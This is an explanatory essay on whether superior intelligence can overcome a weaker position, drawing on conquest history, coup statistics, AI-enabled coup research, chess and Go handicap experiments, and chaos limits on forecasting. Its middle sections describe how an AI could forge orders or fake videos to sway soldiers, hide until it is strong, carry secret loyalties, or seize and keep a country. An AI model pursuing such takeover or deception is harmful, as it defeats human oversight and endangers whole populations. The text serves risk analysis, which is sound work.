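Readers of Kokotajlo's talk objected to treating the local people as a single side. One cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and pointed out that Mexico contained many hostile peoples looking for allies against each other, and especially against the strongest power. The people of the city of Tlaxcala had been enemies of the Aztecs long before Cortés arrived. From their point of view, a thousand foreigners with useful weapons had joined their war. The Tlaxcalans supplied most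 of the army and received favoured treatment afterwards.

The Spaniards also took over institutions that already worked. They didn't speak the local languages at first, so they left local rulers in place and collected tribute and labour much as the Aztecs had. It took them a very long time to govern the region directly. An AI that could give orders to an existing state would likewise not need to build its own.

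This makes the conquests less astonishing, because a tiny force didn't overpower millions of people by itself. Robert Clive of the British East India Company likewise gained control of Bengal in 1757 largely because he had persuaded the commander of the opposing army to change sides. These cases are just as relevant to AI, because modern societies are divided too, and a faction that is losing an election or a war might welcome help from a capable AI without asking what the AI would get in return.

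However, the outsiders had to end up in charge of the alliance, which allies usually try to prevent. Kokotajlo himself asks why no local ruler exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards, and admits that cunning is only part of the answer. The Spaniards had reinforcements from overseas and a distant king they could appeal to, and disease kept weakening their allies. An AI might have similar support if it could copy itself faster than its human partners could find replacements.

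### The conquerors people forget

Anyone who studies only famous conquerors will overestimate how often conquest works. Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them eventually reached Mexico. Narváez came from the same country as Cortés, had similar weapons and may have had just as much experience.

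Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He also says that he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted similar cases from the same period, and that he then found Afonso in a short search. Three such successes from Iberia within 30 years suggest a common cause, but they are not independent tests, because Pizarro followed Cortés's example and both men benefited from the same diseases.

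The failures also suggest that rich, well-organised societies may be easier to take over than scattered ones, provided someone can take control of the central authority. Cortés and Pizarro each found an empire whose people were used to obeying one ruler, so capturing him gave them influence over millions. Narváez found no such ruler in Florida. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who also had no emperor to capture, stayed largely independent of Spain and its successors into the nineteenth century.

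### How often coups succeed

Coup leaders start close to power because they already work for the state. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by this standard.

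The success rate of one half applies only to plotters who got as far as acting. Powell and Thyne rejected 167 alleged coups, mostly plots and rumours, because they found no open attempt to seize power. Counting all of them as real plots that failed would lower the success rate to 36%. Even that figure would leave out plots that were abandoned in secret, which nobody can count.

Plotters also choose when to act. *Coups and regimes* gives a more recent total of 491 attempts since 1950, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. Since a failed plotter may face execution, the low number of attempts and high success rate suggest that people mostly try when they expect to win. The success rate of one half is therefore not the chance that a random group could seize a random government. An AI that was patient and cared about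 failure would also be selective.

The chances of a coup succeeding also vary widely between countries. In the same data, plotters succeeded in nine of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela. Only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts took place in Europe. Coups still happen. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful ones in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025, and Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to their data in August 2026. The general who took power in Niger in 2023 had been head of the presidential guard, so he was well placed to overthrow the president for reasons that had little to do with being cleverer than him.

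### Making others believe that the coup will work

Most coups involve only a small part of the army, so the rest could usually stop them. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why the rest may not act by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. Officers don't want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so the plotters need to convince them that the coup has already won. This is why plotters so often seize the main radio station.

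A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose an officer believes that the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Being on the losing side would cost him *L*, and he values staying loyal to the government at *g*. Joining the plotters then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, while loyalty costs *pL* but gives him *g*. He does better to join if

*p* > 1/2 + *g*/(2*L*).

An officer who values his own safety at *L* = 10 and loyalty to the government at *g* = 2 will join once he thinks the coup has a better than 60% chance of succeeding, even though he would prefer the government to survive. If most officers reason this way, a rumour that the coup is winning can cause it to win. But an officer who values loyalty more than his own safety (*g* > *L*) will never join.

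Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked Davidson, a researcher who applies Singh's theory to AI, whether two thirds of an army would defeat the other third. Davidson said it would if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side. But he said a tenth of the army might be enough if it occupied the right buildings and silenced the senior commanders, because the others couldn't safely ask one another what they thought. He described a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call the top officers together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others have agreed.

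Singh's critics think he gives too much weight to messages. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters gained control of the broadcasts, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. She also suggests that whether plotters can send a convincing message may depend on how people already feel about the government, which would mean that *g* can matter as much as *p* in the calculation.

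Singh found that coup attempts by junior soldiers fail more often than attempts by generals. He attributes this to coordination, since a general can call a meeting of other generals and a sergeant can't. The difference could equally be because generals command more troops. Either way, people who are already powerful have a large advantage, and an AI with no rank would be worse off than a sergeant. But an AI could help someone who had rank, and it might be very good at making a coup look successful by forging orders and faking videos of commanders giving their support.

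Outsiders can also affect these beliefs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, warns that officially declaring a coup too early can help a shaky attempt succeed. A government facing a coup needs to show its soldiers quickly and credibly that it is still in control, and AI could make such messages harder to trust.

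### Replacing the people a coup needs

In all these cases the leaders needed many other people, who could refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove much of this need and let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt this.

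They identify three dangers. Leaders could have AI systems built to obey them rather than the law. Someone could give the systems secret loyalties. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Large numbers of AI copies, like those Karnofsky describes, would do the work, but a human would set their goals.

This is the most direct case of humans using an AI's labour to take control, although it isn't a pure test of what human-level minds could do. The report concentrates on AIs that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber attack. But its central mechanism requires much less capability, because an AI that replaces a soldier or a clerk only has to do that person's job and not refuse.

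Davidson told Filan that AI makes an "executive coup" more likely, his term for an elected leader gradually removing the checks on their own power. His main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020. All 13 conventional coup attempts there failed. Hugo Chávez led one of them in 1992, went to prison, and was elected president in 1998. As president, he could change the system legally, with far more people helping him.

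A leader who tries to seize power today has to keep a broad coalition together and give its members reasons to go along. Officials may resign rather than carry out an order they find abhorrent, while AI systems could carry it out. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers eventually gave power back because so much of society refused to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of the people who refused, such a government could last longer.

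The army is his starkest example. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would struggle to get their help with an illegal seizure of power. Davidson says current law might allow military robots to follow only the president's instructions. Whoever programs the robots would then set *g* in the officer's calculation.

Replacing people with obedient AIs could make a plot much more likely to succeed. Suppose each person in a conspiracy has an independent 2% chance of betraying it. Among a hundred people, the chance that nobody does is 13%. If the plotter replaced 90 of them with obedient AIs, that chance would rise to 82%. If the AIs instead reliably reported illegal orders, the plot would almost certainly fail. If they were all copies of one model, the outcome would depend heavily on how that model behaves.

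Filan suggested that a plot would be hard to start if AIs were as varied in their loyalties as people are. Davidson answered that 10% of them might be enough, provided the other 90% did nothing when the constitutional position was unclear. This is worrying because doing nothing may seem like the safest behaviour to train into a military robot. But soldiers stand aside in a coup partly because they don't know what the others will do. Engineers could build machines that verify orders with one another and with the courts, and test beforehand how they respond to a coup, which no one can do with a human army.

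One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human leader who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for AIs with goals of their own to take power instead. The leader would have to trust the AIs to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to supervise them. This risk makes the plan less attractive to a careful plotter, but it adds to the danger for everyone else. An AI that can seize a country for its owner may also be able to keep it, which connects *AI-enabled coups* to the fear of AI takeover.

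Practical obstacles also stand in the way. An army of robots would take years to build, and legislators, officers and contractors would see it coming. They could insist on safeguards while the government still needed their cooperation. If several companies had systems of similar quality, the leader would also struggle to keep exclusive access to advanced AI, and opponents could use it to plan, communicate and expose forgeries. The report's case is strongest where automation arrives for ordinary reasons and nobody settles whom the machines obey until it is too late.

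AI may change some parts of a coup before others. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, which its developer Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, reduces the number of people a plot would need to cause targeted disruption. A few skilled hackers with such a model could perhaps cut off a ministry's communications at a critical moment. That would help plotters who already have troops, but to take control they would still need people or machines to follow their orders once communications were restored.

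### From one country to the world

A coup gives its leaders only one country, which is far less than takeover requires. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This period is the nearest thing to a test of whether one country can turn a technological lead into world control. The United States also had about half of the world's industrial output, but it didn't try to conquer anyone with its new weapon.

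One explanation for why the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to take control is that it couldn't have succeeded. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and bombers would have had to carry them deep into the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill up to 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. Nor did the threat of atomic attack stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, while the Americans still had their monopoly.

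Another explanation is that American leaders didn't want to. The public was tired of war, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to under two million by 1947. In 1946 the government proposed putting atomic energy under international control, though on terms the Soviet Union rejected. Some very clever people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, but he had no authority to order one.

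If the Americans lacked the means to take control, an AI or its owner would need a larger lead, or one that lasted longer than four years. If they lacked the will, an AI that did want control might succeed with an advantage like theirs. The historical record can't fully separate the two explanations, because a government that badly wanted world control would have built more bombs and kept more soldiers. The Harmon committee's estimates suggest that the Americans lacked the means for most of the period, whatever they wanted.

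The American monopoly on atomic bombs also ended partly because Soviet spies had obtained the design. An AI would be at least as hard to keep secret, because anyone who reached the files could copy it in an afternoon. But an atomic bomb can only destroy, while an AI could help its owner govern, produce and persuade. It could also extend its owner's lead by helping to design better AIs, whereas bombs did not help the Americans design better bombs.

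Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, which is puzzling if each conquest makes the next one easier. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader estimated that pre-industrial empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. Kokotajlo agreed that an empire gets harder to hold together as it grows, because messages have to travel further, its people speak more languages, and they feel less loyalty once their common enemy is weak and distant.

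Modern communications have removed the delay in sending messages, and AI copies that shared one set of goals might not split into rival factions as the Mongols did. An AI might therefore hold a larger empire than any human dynasty could, but it would first have to win one. Coup plotters need to change expectations within one army with one chain of command, and Cortés and Pizarro each had one emperor to capture, but the world has no single ruler. A group that used AI to seize the United States would control roughly a quarter of the world's output. It would then face eight other governments with nuclear weapons, all of which would have had time to see what had happened in Washington.

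## Evidence from games: how much skill makes up for a weaker position

Games make it possible to test how much skill makes up for a weaker position. An organiser can take a piece from the stronger player, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the contest hundreds of times, whereas nobody could repeat the conquest of Mexico with equally experienced invaders but fewer soldiers. Chess players call a handicap like the missing piece "odds" and have long used it to make games between unequal players interesting. The best programs now play far better than any human, so odds games show how big an advantage people need against a superhuman opponent, at least in chess.

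### What a head start is worth

If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than another's, the higher-rated player should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 1,000 gives 0.997. The formula also works backwards: a player who scores 75% is performing about 191 points better than the opposition.

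Games in which a chess program starts without a piece give a rough estimate of that piece's value in rating points. The best programs are rated about 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is rated about 2,850 and a typical master 2,200. If a program gives up a knight and then scores 50% against a person rated 2,600, the knight was worth about 1,000 points. The comparison is loose, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

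In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the physicist titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1,100, describes playing the program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. The rating formula gives such a player one chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish in a normal game. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it started without two bishops, the games were about even. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win one.

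titotal won by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (a pawn is 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), a full side has 39 points and a side without its queen has 30, so the full side is 30% ahead. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the score is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50%. The program also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

An extra piece is worth much less to people who play badly. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (one title below grandmaster) and about 600 when he plays his own students. Among eight-year-olds he puts it at perhaps 50, because they give away pieces so often that one more hardly matters. If the same is true outside chess, people's greater resources would protect them from an AI only to the extent that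 they understood the contest well enough to use them.

titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources is always too great for intelligence to overcome. For chess that is certainly true, since a lone king can't win. But Stockfish is a poor guide to how great the imbalance has to be, because it plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply.

### Programs that expect mistakes

Suppose a chess program playing without its queen can choose between two moves. One is solid and gives it a 5% chance of winning. The other sets a trap that wins if the opponent misses it, which this opponent will do 30% of the time, and loses at once otherwise. A program that assumes perfect replies plays the solid move, because it calculates that the trap will fail. A program that models this opponent accurately sets the trap and wins six times as often.

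*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this effect with Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its ordinary search focuses increasingly on the opponent's best replies, so the longer it searches, the stronger the opponent it assumes. Joshi's version fixes the mix of the opponent's replies early, including mistakes, and uses the remaining time to improve only the program's own moves. Both versions then played without a queen against the same opponent.

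| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more computation eventually made the program worse at winning. According to Arbital, human advice stopped improving chess programs around 2016, but that applies to normal games. Any club player could have advised a queenless Stockfish to avoid exchanges and set traps. A program can therefore be efficient in the earlier sense (people can't improve on its plans) from the normal starting position, but not when it starts a piece down.

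Leela's developers also retrained it on games in which it started without a knight against a program that imitates strong human players, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, playing with an extra knight, beat the ordinary version 7–3, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report. Less than a year later, the specialised version had beaten another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5 at the same handicap.

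This approach can backfire, because a trap that works against most people may be a bad move against someone who sees through it. The program therefore needs a good model of its opponent. Its model is of strong players in general. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could do better still by studying an opponent's past games and predicting that person's mistakes.

### How much the best players need

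These matches show how people have done against the specialised versions of Leela. The time column gives each player's starting time and the seconds added after every move.

| Leela's handicap | Time | Opponent | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 4.5 out of 8 |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 3 out of 18 |
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading blitz player | 2 out of 16 |
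| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 9 out of 31 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Queen, in return for a human knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, blitz rating over 2,700 | 20 out of 34 |

Nakamura's two points with an extra knight were a good result, since other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games, without a single win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). The extra rook helped Nakamura less than he expected (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He also drew a match in which Leela had no queen, though at an even faster pace.

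Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive queen-for-knight games against Leela. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong succeeded, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. The next-best player scored 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so a player with an easily winning position still had to avoid serious mistakes over many moves with little time to think.

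People do much better against Leela in slow games than in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers the 31 slow games that Leela played without a rook. Leela scored 22 points, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that is 155 points better than the average opponent and gives a performance rating of 2,321, about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. With the same handicap in blitz, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela performed at 2,909.

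The difference is about 600 points. In a game of 60 moves, the slow format gives a person two minutes a move and the fast one about five seconds, a twenty-fourth as long. Each doubling of thinking time was therefore worth roughly 130 points to the human side. This is only an estimate, because the two groups contained different players. Leela moves quickly in either format, so a faster clock takes thinking time only from the person. An AI that thinks much faster than people would have a similar advantage wherever events forced people to keep up with it. But a government, unlike a chess player, can sometimes give itself more time, for example by requiring a human signature before anything happens.

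According to Leela Chess Zero's estimates, a player rated about 2,600 is Leela's equal in a slow game with an extra knight, as is a player rated 2,400 with an extra rook. Benjamin, at age 60, did better than these estimates predict. The strongest humans can therefore probably win a slow match with an extra knight, and should win comfortably with an extra rook. In blitz, an extra rook was not enough for Nakamura, and only Xiong has won with a queen for a knight. Much weaker players can win if the handicap is large enough. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had only ever played about 15 normal games beat Leela within nine attempts when it started without any bishops or knights.

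### Speed and strategy in StarCraft

A program can also win by acting faster than people, without planning better. This became an issue with AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play *StarCraft II*, a video game in which two players build up economies and fight at the same time, and neither can see everything the other does. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than a professional.

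Critics replied that AlphaStar's average number of actions per minute was misleading. People make many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar's were precise, and in decisive battles it exceeded 1,000 actions a minute. It could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. Its armies won fights that a human with the same plan would have lost. When one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, played a new version that had to use the camera, he won. He kept threatening its base with a small force, and AlphaStar kept marching its whole army back to defend.

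DeepMind then limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use the game's camera. In 2019, playing anonymously online, this version ranked above 99.8% of players. It therefore kept most of its skill without superhuman speed, but it was no longer clearly better than the best professionals. The limited version is the better test of whether superior planning wins, but the unlimited version may be more relevant to takeover, since a hostile AI would have no reason to slow down.

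### A weakness that people can learn to exploit

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that a much weaker player could beat a Go program far above human level. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's neural network to predict its replies. Like Leela's odds versions, it prepared for its actual opponent rather than a perfect one.

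The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human experts can learn the method and use it to consistently beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

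The adversary beats KataGo, even though it is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. Elo ratings can't describe this because they give each player a single number. KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, so the Elo formula would give the adversary practically no chance against KataGo.

KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to people, although it plays far better than they do on average. Someone who knows the trick can predict the direction of its error, which is overconfidence about the ring, and point to a better move. More search made the error less common but did not remove it. Beating people at nearly everything would not show that a future AI is efficient, particularly if nobody had looked hard for its weaknesses.

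Fixing the weakness has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training, after which the original adversary never won. But a new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to be superhuman. For the second defence, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh adversary with less than 5% as much training as this copy still won 81% of games against it at a lower search setting. The third defence, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, points out that the defences did increase the computing power needed for new attacks.

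The adversary practised by playing huge numbers of games against a copy of its opponent that never learned from losing. People in a conflict with an AI might get only one attempt, against a system that could change its methods. An AI's developers are in a better position because they have copies of it and can look for its weaknesses before releasing it. But an AI with a good enough model of human behaviour could use it to practise against people in the same way. Leela's odds versions already do something like this on a small scale.

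In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, apparently without exploiting this weakness.

### From the board to the world

Skill matters so much in chess partly because the game has no luck. If a coin toss decided half of all games, even a perfect player would score at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is equivalent to a lead of 191 Elo points. Wars and elections involve some luck, though nobody can say how much. Luck matters less if the AI can spread its efforts over thousands of small contests, such as trades, and more if everything depends on one attempt.

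Chess also has no hidden information, only two players and fixed rules. titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal, new technology and a wider choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent side. StarCraft includes some hidden information, and AlphaStar played it well, but neither game lets a player recruit the opponent's pieces, as Cortés in effect did. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a reader notes that a losing chess player who flips over the board has forfeited, unless they can also overpower the opponent and the judges. In the real world, no rule makes such a move a forfeit, and third parties, including other AIs, can join either side.

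The two sides disagree most about the starting position. titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers and faces all the world's armies. That handicap could be far greater than playing without a queen. A reader replied that discovering the AI is also a contest of intelligence, and that the AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. The odds matches can't settle this, because both players know that a game has begun and can see every piece.

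The matches count against the simplest claims on each side. According to titotal, the AI safety educator Robert Miles compared fighting an advanced AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, in which the details hardly matter because the better player will win. But the details matter a great deal if the better player has no queen. On the other side, a sceptic who concluded from Navara's win in March 2024 that an extra knight was enough at those speeds would have been wrong within a year, although the rules and the handicap had not changed.

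## Measured limits: prediction and persuasion

Chess programs kept improving long after they had passed the world champion, because people had left so many good moves undiscovered. Other tasks may leave less room to improve on human performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls the gap between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". An AI seeking control of a country would have to predict events and persuade people to cooperate, so headroom in these two skills matters more here than headroom in chess. Researchers can measure both, and two prominent sceptics have predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at either.

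### Why some tasks leave little room for improvement

A task has little headroom if people already do it almost perfectly, as they do tic-tac-toe, or if nobody can do it well. A superintelligence calling a fair coin toss would be right half the time, as a child would. In a conflict, people who play tic-tac-toe well are safe from a cleverer opponent, but skill doesn't affect a coin toss, so a sensible planner on either side avoids depending on one.

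Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to show that some predictions are like the coin toss. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles at every step, starting from *e*, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 1. It then lasts for

log₂(1/*e*)

steps. With a starting error of one part in a thousand, that is about 10 steps. An instrument a thousand times as precise would start with an error of one part in a million, and the forecast would last about 20 steps. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 10.

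Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a physical example, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 cm. Take two possible paths for the ball that are a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, and the difference is an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk the two paths are at least

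2*L*/*R* × *d* = 5*d*

apart. An uncertainty the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody could say whether the ball will hit the next disk at all. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from starting with a much smaller uncertainty. A player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it on the fourth bounce, so measuring a million times more precisely gains eight bounces.

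Weather may be even harder to predict. Errors about small whirls of air grow faster than errors about large storms, so each finer level of detail that instruments capture extends the forecast by less time than the one before. If each level added half as much time as the last, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. Even endless improvements in measurement would then at most double the length of a useful forecast. Heninger and Johnson put the present limit at about 10 days, after which historical averages for the time of year predict the weather better than simulations do.

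### Steering what nobody can predict

AI Impacts applies this to a kind of story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI sealed in a computer says something to its operator, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with the AI controlling a deadly factory. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, because a tiny uncertainty somewhere along the chain would grow until it swamped the AI's calculations. But AI Impacts accepts that few people's worries depend on plans like this.

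Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reader replied that this undermines the essay's conclusion, because skilled people can keep scoring for a very long time even though nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. The reader added that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. For example, a very fast controller can balance an upright pendulum with small, crude movements, because the pendulum never has time to fall far.

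Suppose the error in a ball's predicted position doubles with every step of a game. If a controller can measure the ball's position to within 1 mm and correct its course after every step, the error never exceeds about 2 mm, however long the game lasts. If the controller can act only once every ten steps, the error reaches about a metre. Steering a system therefore takes much less foresight than predicting it, but the controller has to keep measuring and correcting it at short intervals.

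In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader pointed out that a chaotic system stops behaving as you want once you lose contact with it, and that other controllers who react faster can cancel your influence. To take over by steering a government or a market, an AI has to keep sending messages, spending money and giving orders. Investigators could notice these actions and perhaps cut them off.

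*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more broadly that the argument from chaos proves too much. If unpredictable systems ruled out effective planning, people could not have planned journeys to the Moon. The important question is how much predictable structure people have failed to find, and according to the essay there is no principled reason to assume that little is left. That is fair, but it does not show that much is left, and finding out would require measurement.

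### An extra day of warning

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, yet AI has improved weather forecasts. In August 2026 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's hurricane model. AFP reported in November that the model's three-day forecasts are on average about as accurate as older models' two-day forecasts. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in September that it had predicted storms' paths that season better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The advantage was as much as 30% at five days, but the two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

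The model learned from records of past weather, so the improvement did not require better satellites. Meteorologists had been making forecasts for generations, with large budgets and constant feedback, yet it was still possible to predict at least a day further ahead. So the fact that a subject is chaotic does not show that its experts have reached the limit of prediction. But the gain is one day, well within the limit of roughly two weeks. That gives a city more time to evacuate, but it is far from enough to predict next year's storms.

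### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the headroom in some important tasks is close to zero. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society about as much as electricity did, over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. Much like Patel, they think intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. Their concern is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools, not better brains.

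Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools people use, so they compare it with people who are using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They admit that a person playing chess can hardly do better than copy the program's moves, but they attribute this to the program's speed, and they think speed matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people supervise the rest.

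They then make a testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold "particularly [for] teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". In many areas, they write, chance events cause an "irreducible error" that no forecaster could avoid, and people are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", but acknowledge that it needs some leeway because a machine could easily outdo people in minor ways, such as patience.

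The comparison with people who use AI is reasonable, because an AI attempting a takeover would face opponents who had AI too. But AI would help those opponents only if theirs was about as good as the hostile one and actually worked for them, and if they added something to it or at least didn't make its results worse. The hurricane forecasts are discouraging on this last point. The National Hurricane Center's experts could consult DeepMind's model, which the center counts among its best tools, but their official forecasts of storms' paths were still less accurate than the model's own.

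In a related argument, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest that extra intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods everyone has to rely on rules of thumb, so an AI running a company might have little advantage over a chief executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces an AI's advantage but doubts that it eliminates it, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and finding good rules of thumb is itself hard.

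### Whether the limit is at the human level

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason for the limit to fall exactly at current human performance. They also doubt that there is a single human level, because the best forecaster in a village is worse than the best in a city, who is worse than the best in the world, and better tools improve forecasters at every level.

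They use the history of forecasting as an example. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to score experts' political predictions, and his later research identified a small group of amateurs, now called superforecasters, who did much better than most. Teams of superforecasters, and websites that combine many people's estimates, then did better than individual superforecasters. Someone estimating the limit of forecasting accuracy in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the level of a single superforecaster. Evolution did not select people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached the maximum possible accuracy.

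This makes it unlikely that today's best forecasters are exactly at the limit, but they could still be near it. Records can be broken many times by small amounts. The men's world record for the 100 metres fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009, an improvement of less than 10 percent in almost a century. But a cheap car is far faster than any sprinter, so slow progress among people is weak evidence of what a machine of a different design can do. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may have only a little room left for improvement.

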